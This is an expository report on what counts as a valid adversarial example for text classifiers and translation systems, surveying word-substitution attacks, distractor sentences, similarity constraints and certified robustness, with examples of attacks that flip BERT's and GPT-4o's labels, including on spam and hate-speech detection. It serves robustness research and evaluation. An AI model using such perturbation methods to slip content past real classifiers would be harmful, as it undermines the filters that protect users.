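# What counts as a valid adversarial example in text classification and machine translation

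## Adversarial examples and why text needs its own definition

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The term dates from work on image classifiers in 2013, though researchers had fooled spam filters in much the same way by 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Developers use such examples to look for security holes, and researchers use them to find out what a model has learned. In text, the usual targets are classifiers, which assign labels to documents, and machine translation systems.

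One film review in the Rotten Tomatoes collection reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT, a language model from 2018 that had received extra training on such reviews, labelled it negative, which is correct. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran an automated attack on the model, and one added letter was enough. With "Skip the films" at the start, the prediction became positive. (The caption in the paper has the two labels the other way round, but advice to skip a film is not praise.)

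In this report, x is the original text, x′ is the altered text, f is the victim model (the model under attack), and y is the correct label. The change from x to x′ is the perturbation. This case counts as an error by BERT only because y is the same for both sentences, which any reader can see. An attack that generates thousands of altered texts needs a rule for deciding whether y stays the same, and researchers had such a rule for images.

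### The definition for images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated an image as a long list of pixel values and added a small positive or negative number to each. If η is the list of added numbers, then x′ = x + η, and the perturbation must satisfy

‖η‖∞ < ε

The left side is the largest change to any single value, and ε is a small number fixed in advance. Digital images often keep only 8 bits per pixel, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. The argument for the bound was that a classifier should therefore not treat two images differently when they differ by less than that. In the demonstration on photographs, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the classifier converts the image to real numbers.

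Changes this small can matter because they add up across many pixels. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the sum increases by εmn. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the increase is 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same method to work on them, and found that it did.

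The bound also removes the need for a person to label x′. If nobody can see the difference between x and x′, they must have the same correct label. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained models on altered images, they copied each label from the original. But choosing the bound still required some judgement about human eyesight. For handwritten digits they allowed ε = 0.25, a change anyone can see, reasoning that each pixel is roughly ink or no ink and people can still read the digit.

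Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the distance bound, typically 8/255 per pixel, as a proxy for visual similarity. A robust model must withstand every change within the bound, but doing so does not prove that it is robust, because other harmless changes lie outside. The bound still gave researchers a fixed problem on which to compare methods, though that problem remains largely unsolved, according to *Position*. Theoretical work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the bound.

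### Why the image definition fails for text

Text consists of separate symbols, so a word such as "film" cannot be changed by 0.007 as a pixel value can. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that text has no standard distance measure comparable to the norm used for images. Language models convert words into embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) with measurable distances between them. But a small step away from the vector for "film" may land on a point that belongs to no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Moving only between points that belong to words can still change the meaning, because embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as "fast" and "slow" do.

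Counting edits also gives a distance between texts, but it reflects meaning poorly. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. "The film is not good" is only 4 edits from "The film is good", which reverses the verdict, but 7 edits from "The film is bad", which keeps it.

Invisibility fails as a criterion for a simpler reason, which is that two texts nobody can tell apart are the same text. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, makes this point, and *destroR* (2025), a robustness benchmark for sentiment classifiers in Bangla, starts from the same observation. There are marginal exceptions, such as replacing a lower-case l with a capital I, which a reader can miss. However, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural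 Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that such swaps are either almost undetectable or very obvious, depending on the font.

A visible change is harmless if the correct answer stays the same, as it does with the extra letter in "films". But editing a text can also change the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Michel and colleagues give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A definition that ignores meaning would accept this as a valid perturbation and would count a correct translation of the new sentence as a failure.

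Real attacks produce many such cases. TextFooler, a 2019 attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a positive review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which switched BERT's label from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues cite the pair as an example of the attack failing to preserve meaning, and it is hard to call the new label an error.

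Papers from 2026 still contain examples of this kind. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack called BAE replaces sorrow with "humor" and tears with "greed" in a line about a film in which sorrow and tears cascade over the screen. It is unclear whether the line still expresses the same opinion of the film. *RTD-Guard* (2026) includes a news item about an e-mail scam aimed at a police "fraud squad chief". The attack changes this phrase to "hoax battalion leiter" (the last word is German for leader), and the classifier moves the story from Sci/Tech to World. The new phrase is nonsense, but most readers would probably still file the story under Sci/Tech, so an attack can damage a text's meaning without changing its correct label.

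To preserve meaning, attack designers usually allow only replacement words whose embeddings are close to the original word's. However, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several studies in which attacks with such limits still failed to preserve meaning.

For text, researchers have replaced the image definition with two different ideas, which TextAttack uses to sort attacks. The first is that x′ must look like x, apart from a few changed characters or plausible typing errors, and the second is that x′ must mean the same as x, however different it looks.

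### Classifiers, translation systems and what an attacker wants

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. The labels may be just positive and negative for a film review, or topics for a news item. In another common task, the model must label two sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each input has one correct label, so the model's answer is either right or wrong.

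In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given that a runner in purple strives for the finish line, the model correctly answered that "a runner wants to head for the finish line" follows. When they changed "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence, the model answered that the sentences contradict each other. That answer is wrong even if a strict reader objects that not every runner is a racer, because the second sentence would then neither follow from the first nor contradict it.

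A sentence may have many correct translations. The French "Pourquoi faire cela ?" can become "Why do this?" or "Why do that?", and switching from one to the other after a perturbation is not an error. Researchers therefore score the output against a reference translation written by a person. In translation, y stands for this reference, and failure is a matter of degree.

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand, f(x′) = t with t ≠ y. With only two labels, the two goals are the same. An untargeted attack on a translation system tries to lower the quality of the output as much as possible, while a targeted attack tries to force a specific change, such as making a chosen word appear. Roth and colleagues describe a targeted attack from Wallace and others (2020).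 An English-to-German system translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but when the attackers changed the figure to 102°F, the German output gave the temperature as a mild 22°C.

Attacks also differ in the size of the piece they alter:

- Character edits change letters inside a word, as when Michel and colleagues turn "Pourquoi" into "Puorquoi".
- Word edits replace, insert or delete whole words; a synonym substitution attack replaces words with supposed synonyms until the model's output changes.
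- Sentence edits paraphrase a whole sentence or add a new one to the document.

Alzantot and colleagues give a clear example of an attack that edits words. In a review complaining of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, their attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and made two smaller swaps. A sentiment classifier had classified the original review as negative with 78% confidence, but it classified the edited version as positive with 60% confidence.

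### Scores for comparing two texts

Nobody can read every altered text, so researchers lean on automatic scores of how similar x and x′ are. One family works on vectors. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and its makers train it so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares two vectors p and q by the angle between them:

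cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

where ‖p‖ is the length of p. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. It works for the embeddings of single words as well.

Another family of measures, originally used to score translations against references, counts overlap. BLEU measures what share of the word sequences in one text also occur in the other, with a penalty for texts that are too short. It counts only exact matches, so a synonym or a different word ending is a miss. chrF compares sequences of characters instead. It combines the share of the tested text that occurs in the reference with the share of the reference that occurs in the tested text, and its usual version gives the second share more weight.

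A simplified calculation shows the difference between matching words and matching letters. If the reference is "skip the film" and the tested text is "skip the films", two of the three words match, and so does one of the two word pairs. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes a root, giving √(2/3 × 1/2) ≈ 0.58, although full BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words. A letter-based score can instead compare pairs of neighbouring letters, ignoring spaces. Ten of the tested text's 11 pairs occur in the reference, and all 10 of the reference's pairs occur in the tested text, which gives a score of 0.98 with the usual weighting.

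"See the film" gives the opposite advice but gets the same word score, 0.58, because two of its three words and one of its two word pairs match. The letter-pair score falls to 0.61, but only because "see" and "skip" share few letters. Neither score measures what the sentences recommend.

### Valid examples and successful attacks

An altered text can be tested for validity and for success, and much confusion in this field comes from conflating the two. Morris and colleagues separate them in their notation. Each of the constraints C₁, …, Cₙ compares the original text x with the altered text x′ and returns yes or no. One constraint might check that the meaning is the same, and another that the cosine similarity exceeds some minimum. A separate goal function G returns yes if the victim model's output on x′ is wrong in the way the attacker wanted. An x′ that passes every constraint is a valid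 example, and the attack is successful if G also returns yes.

The constraints do not involve the victim model, so one can check whether x′ is valid without the model. If a classifier still labels the review with the horrific acting negative, the altered review is still valid, but the attack has failed. In the sappy motorbike example, the label flipped, but the text is not valid because it fails a constraint on meaning. Usage in the literature is looser. TextAttack, for example, calls a paraphrase a valid adversarial example only when it also changes the model's prediction.

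Validity also depends on the choice of constraints. Roth and colleagues show this with the temperature sentence. If x′ must keep the meaning of x, then "Save me it's above 100°F" is valid and the version with 102°F is not, because 102 is a different number. If x′ need only look unsuspicious to a reader, the 102°F version is valid too. The German output is 22°C in both cases, but the 102°F version counts as a successful attack only under the looser rule.

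## When a changed text counts as adversarial for a classifier

Most definitions of an adversarial example for a text classifier combine three conditions:

1. The model labels the original text correctly: f(x) = y.
2. The model labels the altered text incorrectly: f(x′) ≠ y.
3. The correct label of the altered text is still y.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) gives an example that meets all three. A sentiment classifier labelled a film review containing the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. After an attack changed "found" to "discovered", the classifier labelled the review positive, although it was just as scathing.

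### What each condition rules out

The first condition rules out errors that the attack did not cause. If the classifier had already labelled the original review positive, it could make the same mistake on the altered version regardless of the word "discovered". The condition matters even more when an attack counts any change in the prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), as a success, because an edit that moved the model from a wrong label to the right one would then count as fooling it. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid et al., 2025) avoids the problem by attacking only texts that its models had classified correctly. For images, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) requires that an algorithm produced x′ from x, which separates adversarial examples from inputs that a model gets wrong without interference.

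Without the second condition, any harmless edit would qualify, even if the model still gave the correct label.

The third condition rules out correct answers that look like errors. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) discusses a review that ranks a film among an actor's best screen work. An attack appended the words "cram cheesy", and the classifier went from near certainty that the review was positive to 66% confidence that it was negative. The added words are ungrammatical, but they may mean that the film is cheesy, in which case negative could be the right label.

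A program can check the first two conditions by running the model and comparing labels. The third concerns the correct label of a text that nobody has labelled, and the formal definitions differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Constraints and similarity scores

In the framework of Morris and colleagues, the search starts from a text x that the model labels correctly. The goal function G covers the second condition, and the constraints C₁, …, Cₙ serve as a proxy for the third. The usual constraint is that x′ must keep the meaning of x. This assumes that texts with the same meaning have the same correct label, which has exceptions.

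The framework can describe very different attacks because it accepts any list of constraints, but they catch only the kinds of damage that their designer thought to test for. Changing "Skip" to "See" in the Philip Glass review would pass a grammar check and a limit of one changed word, even though the review would then recommend the film.

Many attacks enforce the constraint on meaning by requiring the similarity between x and x′ to exceed a minimum, which varies from attack to attack. Morris and colleagues give the minimum similarity between the embeddings of a word and its replacement as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for GeneticAttack, the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A replacement with a similarity of 0.6 therefore meets TextFooler's minimum but not GeneticAttack's.

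Choosing a better minimum does not always help. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) describes a mismatch between distance and correct label, in which an edit that keeps the label takes the text further from the original than one that changes it. For example, "The film is not good" is fewer character edits away from "The film is good" than from "The film is bad", so any limit loose enough to allow the version that keeps the label also allows the one that reverses it. Sentence encoders compare meaning better than edit counts do, but their scores can go wrong in the same way.

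Henderson and colleagues replace the fixed minimum with a ratio that they call adversarial gain:

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′)

The gain is the distance between the model's outputs divided by the distance between the two texts. A large change in the output is suspicious if the text has hardly changed, and less so if the text has changed a lot. To decide what counts as unusual, the same ratio was calculated for pairs of unaltered texts. When the distance between inputs was measured with a sentence encoder and outputs were compared as probabilities, ordinary reviews had an average gain of 0.85. The "cram cheesy" example scored 1.34, which is fairly close to that average. Another attack changed "dumb" to "ineffective" in "as lively and as fun as it is unapologetically dumb" and scored 4.94.

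A high gain makes an error more likely but does not prove there is one, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on the encoder. When an attack added the stray words "fiorentino brio" to a review calling a film forgettable, the encoder gave a distance of 0.0 between the two versions, so the gain was infinite.

### Sets of allowed substitutions

Research on certified robustness, which tries to prove that no attack of a given kind can succeed, needs a precise list of the texts an attacker may produce. Jia and colleagues give each position i in the text a set S(x, i) of allowed words, including the original word. The attacker may choose any word from each set, which gives the neighbourhood

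B(x, y) = {(x′, y) : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i}

Every text in the neighbourhood B has the label y by definition, much as altered images keep the label of the original. A model is robust at x if it gives the label y to every text in B.

The median film review in the IMDb collection has 10³¹ allowed versions, too many to test one at a time, so Jia and colleagues calculated bounds instead. For each word position, their method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. If the correct label still scores highest under the worst values within the final bounds, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the prediction.

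They compared this guarantee with a search attack on 1,000 reviews. After the attack, a convolutional network (a common type of neural network) with ordinary training was still correct on 7.9% of the reviews, while the bounds guaranteed correct answers on only 0.1%. Training the network to tighten the bounds raised these figures to 75.0% and 74.2%. The true share of reviews on which the network is robust lies between the two figures, because a stronger attack might find more errors and a tighter calculation might guarantee more reviews. Training to tighten the bounds also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

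The guarantee does not ensure that y is the correct label for every text in the neighbourhood. If one allowed substitution reverses a review's opinion, a certified model is guaranteed to misclassify that version. Jia and colleagues chose each word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space designed to keep antonyms apart, and they used a language model to filter out nonsense. Even so, chains of neighbours connected 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The attack by Alzantot and colleagues could move along such a chain because it could replace the same word several times. Jia and colleagues therefore defined the allowed words relative to the original text and prohibited repeated replacement.

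A single word substitution can also change the meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind" becoming "the whole competition of human kind". Definitions often don't account for this. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, define the neighbourhood of a text x as the texts a human would give the same label as x, but for word substitutions they build it from a fixed list of similar words. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) also assumes that the candidate words leave the meaning unchanged.

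These neighbourhoods also leave out many texts whose correct label is y. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked* that a proof that covers "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" does not cover "an enjoyable thriller". A certified model can therefore still fail on an ordinary paraphrase.

### Disagreement with an oracle

An oracle is an idealised judge that always gives the correct label. If O(x) is the oracle's label for x, the third condition becomes O(x′) = O(x) = y, which needs no distance or word list. Henderson and colleagues define a mistake as any output that differs from the oracle's. They note that in some fields the oracle's answer is known beforehand. For example, a malicious program remains malicious however its author disguises it, so a detector that labels it safe makes a mistake.

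The correct label for a text is rarely certain, so people have to judge it in place of an oracle. Their judgments are not always consistent. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which people sometimes changed their own answers after the perturbation. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) reports that even on unaltered film reviews, human readers matched the recorded label only 94.3% of the time.

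Some researchers now use a language model as the stand-in. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack on classifiers that reveal only their final label, used GPT-4o to check whether attacks on BERT had succeeded by changing the meaning. Depending on the attack, between 61% and 66% of the altered film reviews passed. The changes may have altered the meaning of a review that failed, or GPT-4o may have made a mistake, since it labelled only 91.5% of the original reviews correctly.

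The oracle of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska can also reject a text. For the task of judging film reviews, it rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto, because a recipe expresses no opinion of a film. An ordinary sentiment classifier has to call the recipe positive or negative. An attack can replace so many words that x′ no longer expresses any opinion. The third condition then fails because x′ has no correct label, so the classifier's answer is neither right nor wrong. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) mentions attacks that deliberately exploit this inability to reject a text, by producing nonsensical sentences on which sentence-pair classifiers keep their original answer.

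La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also drop the requirement that the label stay the same. They start from a linguistic rule, such as negation, which turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". The model is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, where p is its normal accuracy and τ is a small allowance. A model that always predicts "positive" would fail this test but pass any test that checks only whether the prediction stays the same.

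### Four outcomes for one review

Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's general aim as f(x′) ≠ O(x′), meaning the model and the oracle disagree about the altered text. This is broader than the three conditions because the disagreement can arise in two ways. The table shows both with variants of the Philip Glass review, a negative review that BERT labelled correctly. The "films" variant is the real attack result from Morris and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrations.

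| | Prediction stays negative | Prediction becomes positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays negative** | "Skip the movie and buy…" The model is right. | "Skip the films and buy…" The model is wrong: a standard adversarial example. |
| **Correct label becomes positive** | "See the film and buy…" The model is wrong: it has missed a real change. | "See the film and buy…" The model is right. |

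When a classifier has more than two labels, its prediction can change together with the correct label and still be wrong. For example, an edit might turn a sports story into a business story, while the classifier changes its prediction from sports to politics. With only two labels, this can't happen if the original prediction was correct.

The row depends only on the text, and the column depends on the model. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses this distinction to divide the allowed changes to an image into those that preserve the oracle's label and those that alter it, before any model is involved. A certificate that requires the same prediction across the whole neighbourhood is appropriate only if no allowed change alters the oracle's label.

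### When the label changes and the prediction does not

Jacobsen and colleagues call the error in the lower left cell an invariance-based adversarial example. They define it as an x′ that an algorithm produces from x, where the model's output stays the same but the oracle's label changes. Chen and colleagues call such examples "obstinate" and the standard kind "fickle".

Testing a classifier for only one kind of error is not enough. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in the standard sense, because no perturbation can change its prediction, yet it misses every change in the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues found a milder form of this failure in models that recognise handwritten digits. They altered images by at most 0.3 per pixel, and in 21% of cases people then saw a different digit. On those images, models trained to withstand such changes agreed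 with the human label less than 5% of the time. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced the same failure in models with a mathematical proof of robustness, which guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same even on images whose correct label had changed.

Chen and colleagues produced both kinds of error in text by substituting words. In one task, BERT had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. It correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a question about the main difference between the two. Changing "digital" to "digitized" made BERT classify the pair as non-duplicates, which is a standard adversarial example. Changing "difference" to "sameness" reversed the meaning of the first question, but BERT still classified the pair as duplicates,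 and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

They then tested whether protection against the first kind of error makes the second more common. They used *SAFER* (2020), a training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms so that the model learns to ignore the difference. They also built their own method, which moves the model's internal representation of a text closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. The table gives results for BERT on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack columns show the share of attacks that succeeded.

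| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| *SAFER* | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Synonym training removed most errors of the standard kind but made the model somewhat more likely to miss a real change in meaning. The balanced method reduced both kinds of error, though it protected less well against synonyms than synonym training did. Ordinary accuracy barely differed between the three models, so comparing it would not reveal these differences.

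The antonym figures depend on the assumption that replacing one word with its antonym changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues admit that it does not always. For example, "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still implies "we should have some outdoor activities" after "great" becomes "bad", because the implication comes from the second half. Some answers counted as failures may therefore be correct. The researchers limited the problem by choosing tasks where antonyms usually matter and by leaving out sentence pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change.

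Gardner and colleagues avoided the assumption by having experts edit test examples by hand and assign the new labels. This produces a contrast set, a group of small variations on one example whose correct labels usually differ from the original's. In one IMDb review, the experts changed a complaint that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience into praise for its "deep connection". They did not consult a model while editing, because that would have biased the set towards that model's weaknesses. For this reason Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

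On 488 IMDb reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited versions. It labelled both versions of a review correctly in 77.8% of cases. Human accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so reading difficulty does not explain BERT's drop. A low score on a contrast set shows that the model's decision boundary is misplaced, but a high score does not prove the boundary is correct everywhere, because the experts wrote only a few of the possible variations.

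The BERT results are several years old, but later language models have related problems. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) changed task instructions instead of texts to classify, and found that models often mishandled a change to one pivotal word.

### Language models and multi-label classifiers

A large language model can act as a classifier without special training. The user supplies an instruction and a text, and a program matches the model's answer to a label. Sultana and colleagues applied the three conditions almost unchanged when they attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, on tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech. An altered text counted as adversarial if it preserved the original meaning and the model misclassified it.

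A language model also scored how similar in meaning each altered text was to the original. Llama-3-70B gave dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or more, with nothing in between, so Sultana and colleagues set its minimum at 6. For GPT-4o they chose 7. A high score did not always mean that the original label still applied. When the researchers read the altered texts, they found that some hateful comments had become less aggressive and that spam messages often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. In fake news, the attacking model sometimes inserted fictional scenarios and still received a high similarity score. A softened comment may no longer be hateful, and a message with no way to reach the sender may no longer work as spam, so the classifier's new label could be correct.

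*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a language model answers with a label that is not on the list it was given. For example, a model asked to choose among sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise may reply "happy". The paper counts an attack as successful if the changed text gets a different label from the original. Read literally, this condition includes a switch from "joy" to "happy", although the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

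The second complication is that a multi-label classifier may assign several labels to one text, and a different number to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore treat success as a matter of degree. If L is the set of labels that the model gives to x, and L′ is the set that it gives to x′, the score for one text is

1 − |L ∩ L′| / |L|

where the vertical bars count the labels in a set. This is the share of the original labels that the attack has removed, and the overall success rate is the average over all texts. Suppose that the model labels a message with joy, surprise and love. If only joy remains after the attack, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If all three disappear, the score is 1.

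Labels that the attack adds do not affect the score. If the model keeps joy, surprise and love but adds anger, the score is 0, even though anger may be wrong. The formula also compares the model's new answer with its first answer rather than with the correct labels, so it drops the first of the three conditions. If surprise was a mistake and the attack removes it, the model has improved, but the attack still scores 0.33. A stricter version would require the model to give exactly the correct set for x and a different set for x′, while the correct set stays the same. That was hard to apply in these experiments because the texts came from collections labelled with six emotions or five grades of sentiment, whereas the models had learned the labels of a different collection, GoEmotions.

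With one query per text, the attack scored 52.87% against one of these models, so on average a text lost slightly more than half of its original labels. To limit changes in meaning, Wang and colleagues stop the attack once the cosine similarity between x and x′ drops to 0.94 or below. As written, however, their rule keeps the version that triggered the stop rather than the one before it. The average similarity stayed above 0.96, but an average doesn't show whether each text still deserved its original labels.

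## Preserving the label and preserving the meaning

The third condition compares the labels of two texts, not the texts themselves as a similarity score does. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) distinguish preserving meaning from preserving the label. An edit can do either without the other. It preserves meaning if x′ means the same as x, and it preserves the label if the correct label of x′, y′, is the same as y, the correct label of x.

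| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | "Skip the film" → "Skip the movie". Task: sentiment. Both are negative. | "Why do you weep?" → "Wherefore do you weep?" Task: dating the English. Modern becomes Early Modern. |
| **Meaning changes** | "Skip the film" → "Skip the play". Task: sentiment. Both are negative, about different works. | "Skip the film" → "See the film". Task: sentiment. Negative becomes positive. |

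Morris and colleagues give the example of "why" and "wherefore". The two words mean the same thing, but anyone dating a sentence by its vocabulary would give a different date if one replaced the other.

Each cell names a task because whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Changing "film" to "play" keeps the correct label if the classifier sorts reviews by sentiment, but not if it sorts them by art form. Whether the original and edited sentences mean the same thing does not depend on the classifier.

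### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, changed the meaning of the input on purpose. The models they attacked answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by copying a few words from the text, so the correct answer serves as the label. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing because "most edits to a sentence do actually change its meaning". Instead, they left the question and the existing paragraph unchanged and added one sentence at the end of the paragraph. Their only firm requirement was that the new sentence not contradict the correct answer.

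In one example, the paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." After it was added, one system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. The invented fact changes the paragraph's meaning, but the correct answer is still Elway.

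To build such sentences, a program first replaces the question's nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and its names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television becomes one about NBC and foreign television. The program then picks a fake answer of a suitable type and combines it with the altered question to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and a second group removes any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

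Changing the question keeps the example valid because a statement about NBC does not answer a question about ABC. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which one system had failed and found only one sentence that contradicted the correct answer. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which was too small a change.

The average F1 score of sixteen systems, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The human score fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. That drop may overstate how much the sentences misled people, because the test counted the worst human answer over up to five versions of each paragraph, which gave people several chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, they scored 89.2%.

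Another version of the attack added ten words of gibberish and cut the average score of four systems to 6.7%. None of the 100 cases that Jia and Liang checked contradicted the correct answer. An example can therefore preserve the label and still contain text that no person would write.

### The argument from meaning to label

Designers who check the meaning instead of the label rely on an argument with two premises:

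1. The edit keeps the meaning, so x′ says what x says.
2. The correct label depends only on what a text says.
3. Therefore, x′ has the same correct label as x.

The second premise is that the label depends only on meaning, so y = g(m(x)) for some function g, where m(x) is the meaning of x. If m(x′) = m(x), then x and x′ must have the same label. Sultana and colleagues still use this argument, as their definition has no separate condition on the label.

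The reasoning is valid, but only in one direction. "Skip the play" does not preserve the original meaning but keeps its label, so a failed meaning check does not prove that the label is wrong.

Both premises must also use an equally strict standard for "the same meaning", which is a less obvious difficulty. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers who checked paraphrases had to reject a pair for a changed number, a flipped negation, a changed modality (such as "will" for "may") or any weakening that altered the claim. Under rules this strict, the second premise is fairly safe for many tasks, but few edits pass. If the judges accept any two sentences with similar meanings, many more edits pass, but similar sentences can deserve different labels.

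### Sentiment

For sentiment, the second premise mostly holds, because the opinion is part of what a review says. The first premise is the problem. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* trained a text generator to change a classifier's prediction. The generator tended to produce reviews that the classifier scored, with high confidence, as having the opposite sentiment, because the easiest way to get a negative review classified as positive is to rewrite it as a positive one.

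Label preservation is the better constraint for sentiment classification because the label doesn't depend on most of what a review says. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) requires that a human reader still recognize the original sentiment after the edit. "Skip the play" is a valid test of a sentiment classifier if the edit changed the subject of the review but not its sentiment. Preserving meaning matters more if the attacker wants to convey a particular message. For example, a fake review meant to damage one restaurant is useless if the edit moves the complaint to another.

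### Inference between sentences

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested the argument directly in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*. In their task, the label records whether one sentence implies another. A paraphrasing model rewrote one or both sentences, and crowdworkers kept the rewrites that were grammatical and similar in meaning to the original. This left 1,178 pairs that met the first premise in its loose sense. The researchers then read these pairs and found that the old label no longer fit 52 of them (4%).

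After the researchers removed that 4% of pairs, the most stable model changed its prediction on only 8% of the rest. Bad labels at a rate of 4% could account for a large part of a result that small.

One of the retained pairs shows that strict sameness is not necessary either. The first sentence said that security for a summit "is expected to top $150 million", and the paraphrase said that it "will top" that sum. A strict judge would reject the paraphrase because it turns an expectation into a definite prediction. But the second sentence said that more than $150 million would probably be spent, which follows from either version. Without "probably", the second sentence would clearly follow only from the paraphrase.

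The same small change can thus alter the label of one sentence pair but not another. For natural language inference, someone has to check the label of the whole pair, no matter how faithful the paraphrase looks by itself.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, use a constraint stricter than preserving the label but looser than preserving the meaning. A rewrite must keep the correct label, must not contradict the rest of the problem, and must fit the situation that the original describes. In one problem, the model has to decide whether being too lazy to get out of bed makes it more or less acceptable to cancel a job interview. This can be rewritten as lacking the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed, but not as feeling sick, because illness is a much better excuse.

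In another problem, two men carrying skateboards adjust their wheels as they walk, which suggests that they are going to a skate park. Srikanth and colleagues reject a version in which the men re-wax their boards. That version arguably suggests a skate park just as strongly, so a constraint on the label alone would allow it, but it describes a different situation.

### Style and authorship

Preserving a text's meaning does not guarantee that its correct label stays the same when the label depends on how the text is written. "The dogs barks" and "The dogs bark" mean the same thing, but a classifier that judges grammar should label them differently. For such tasks, the designer of an attack has to preserve the feature being classified, which in this example is grammaticality.

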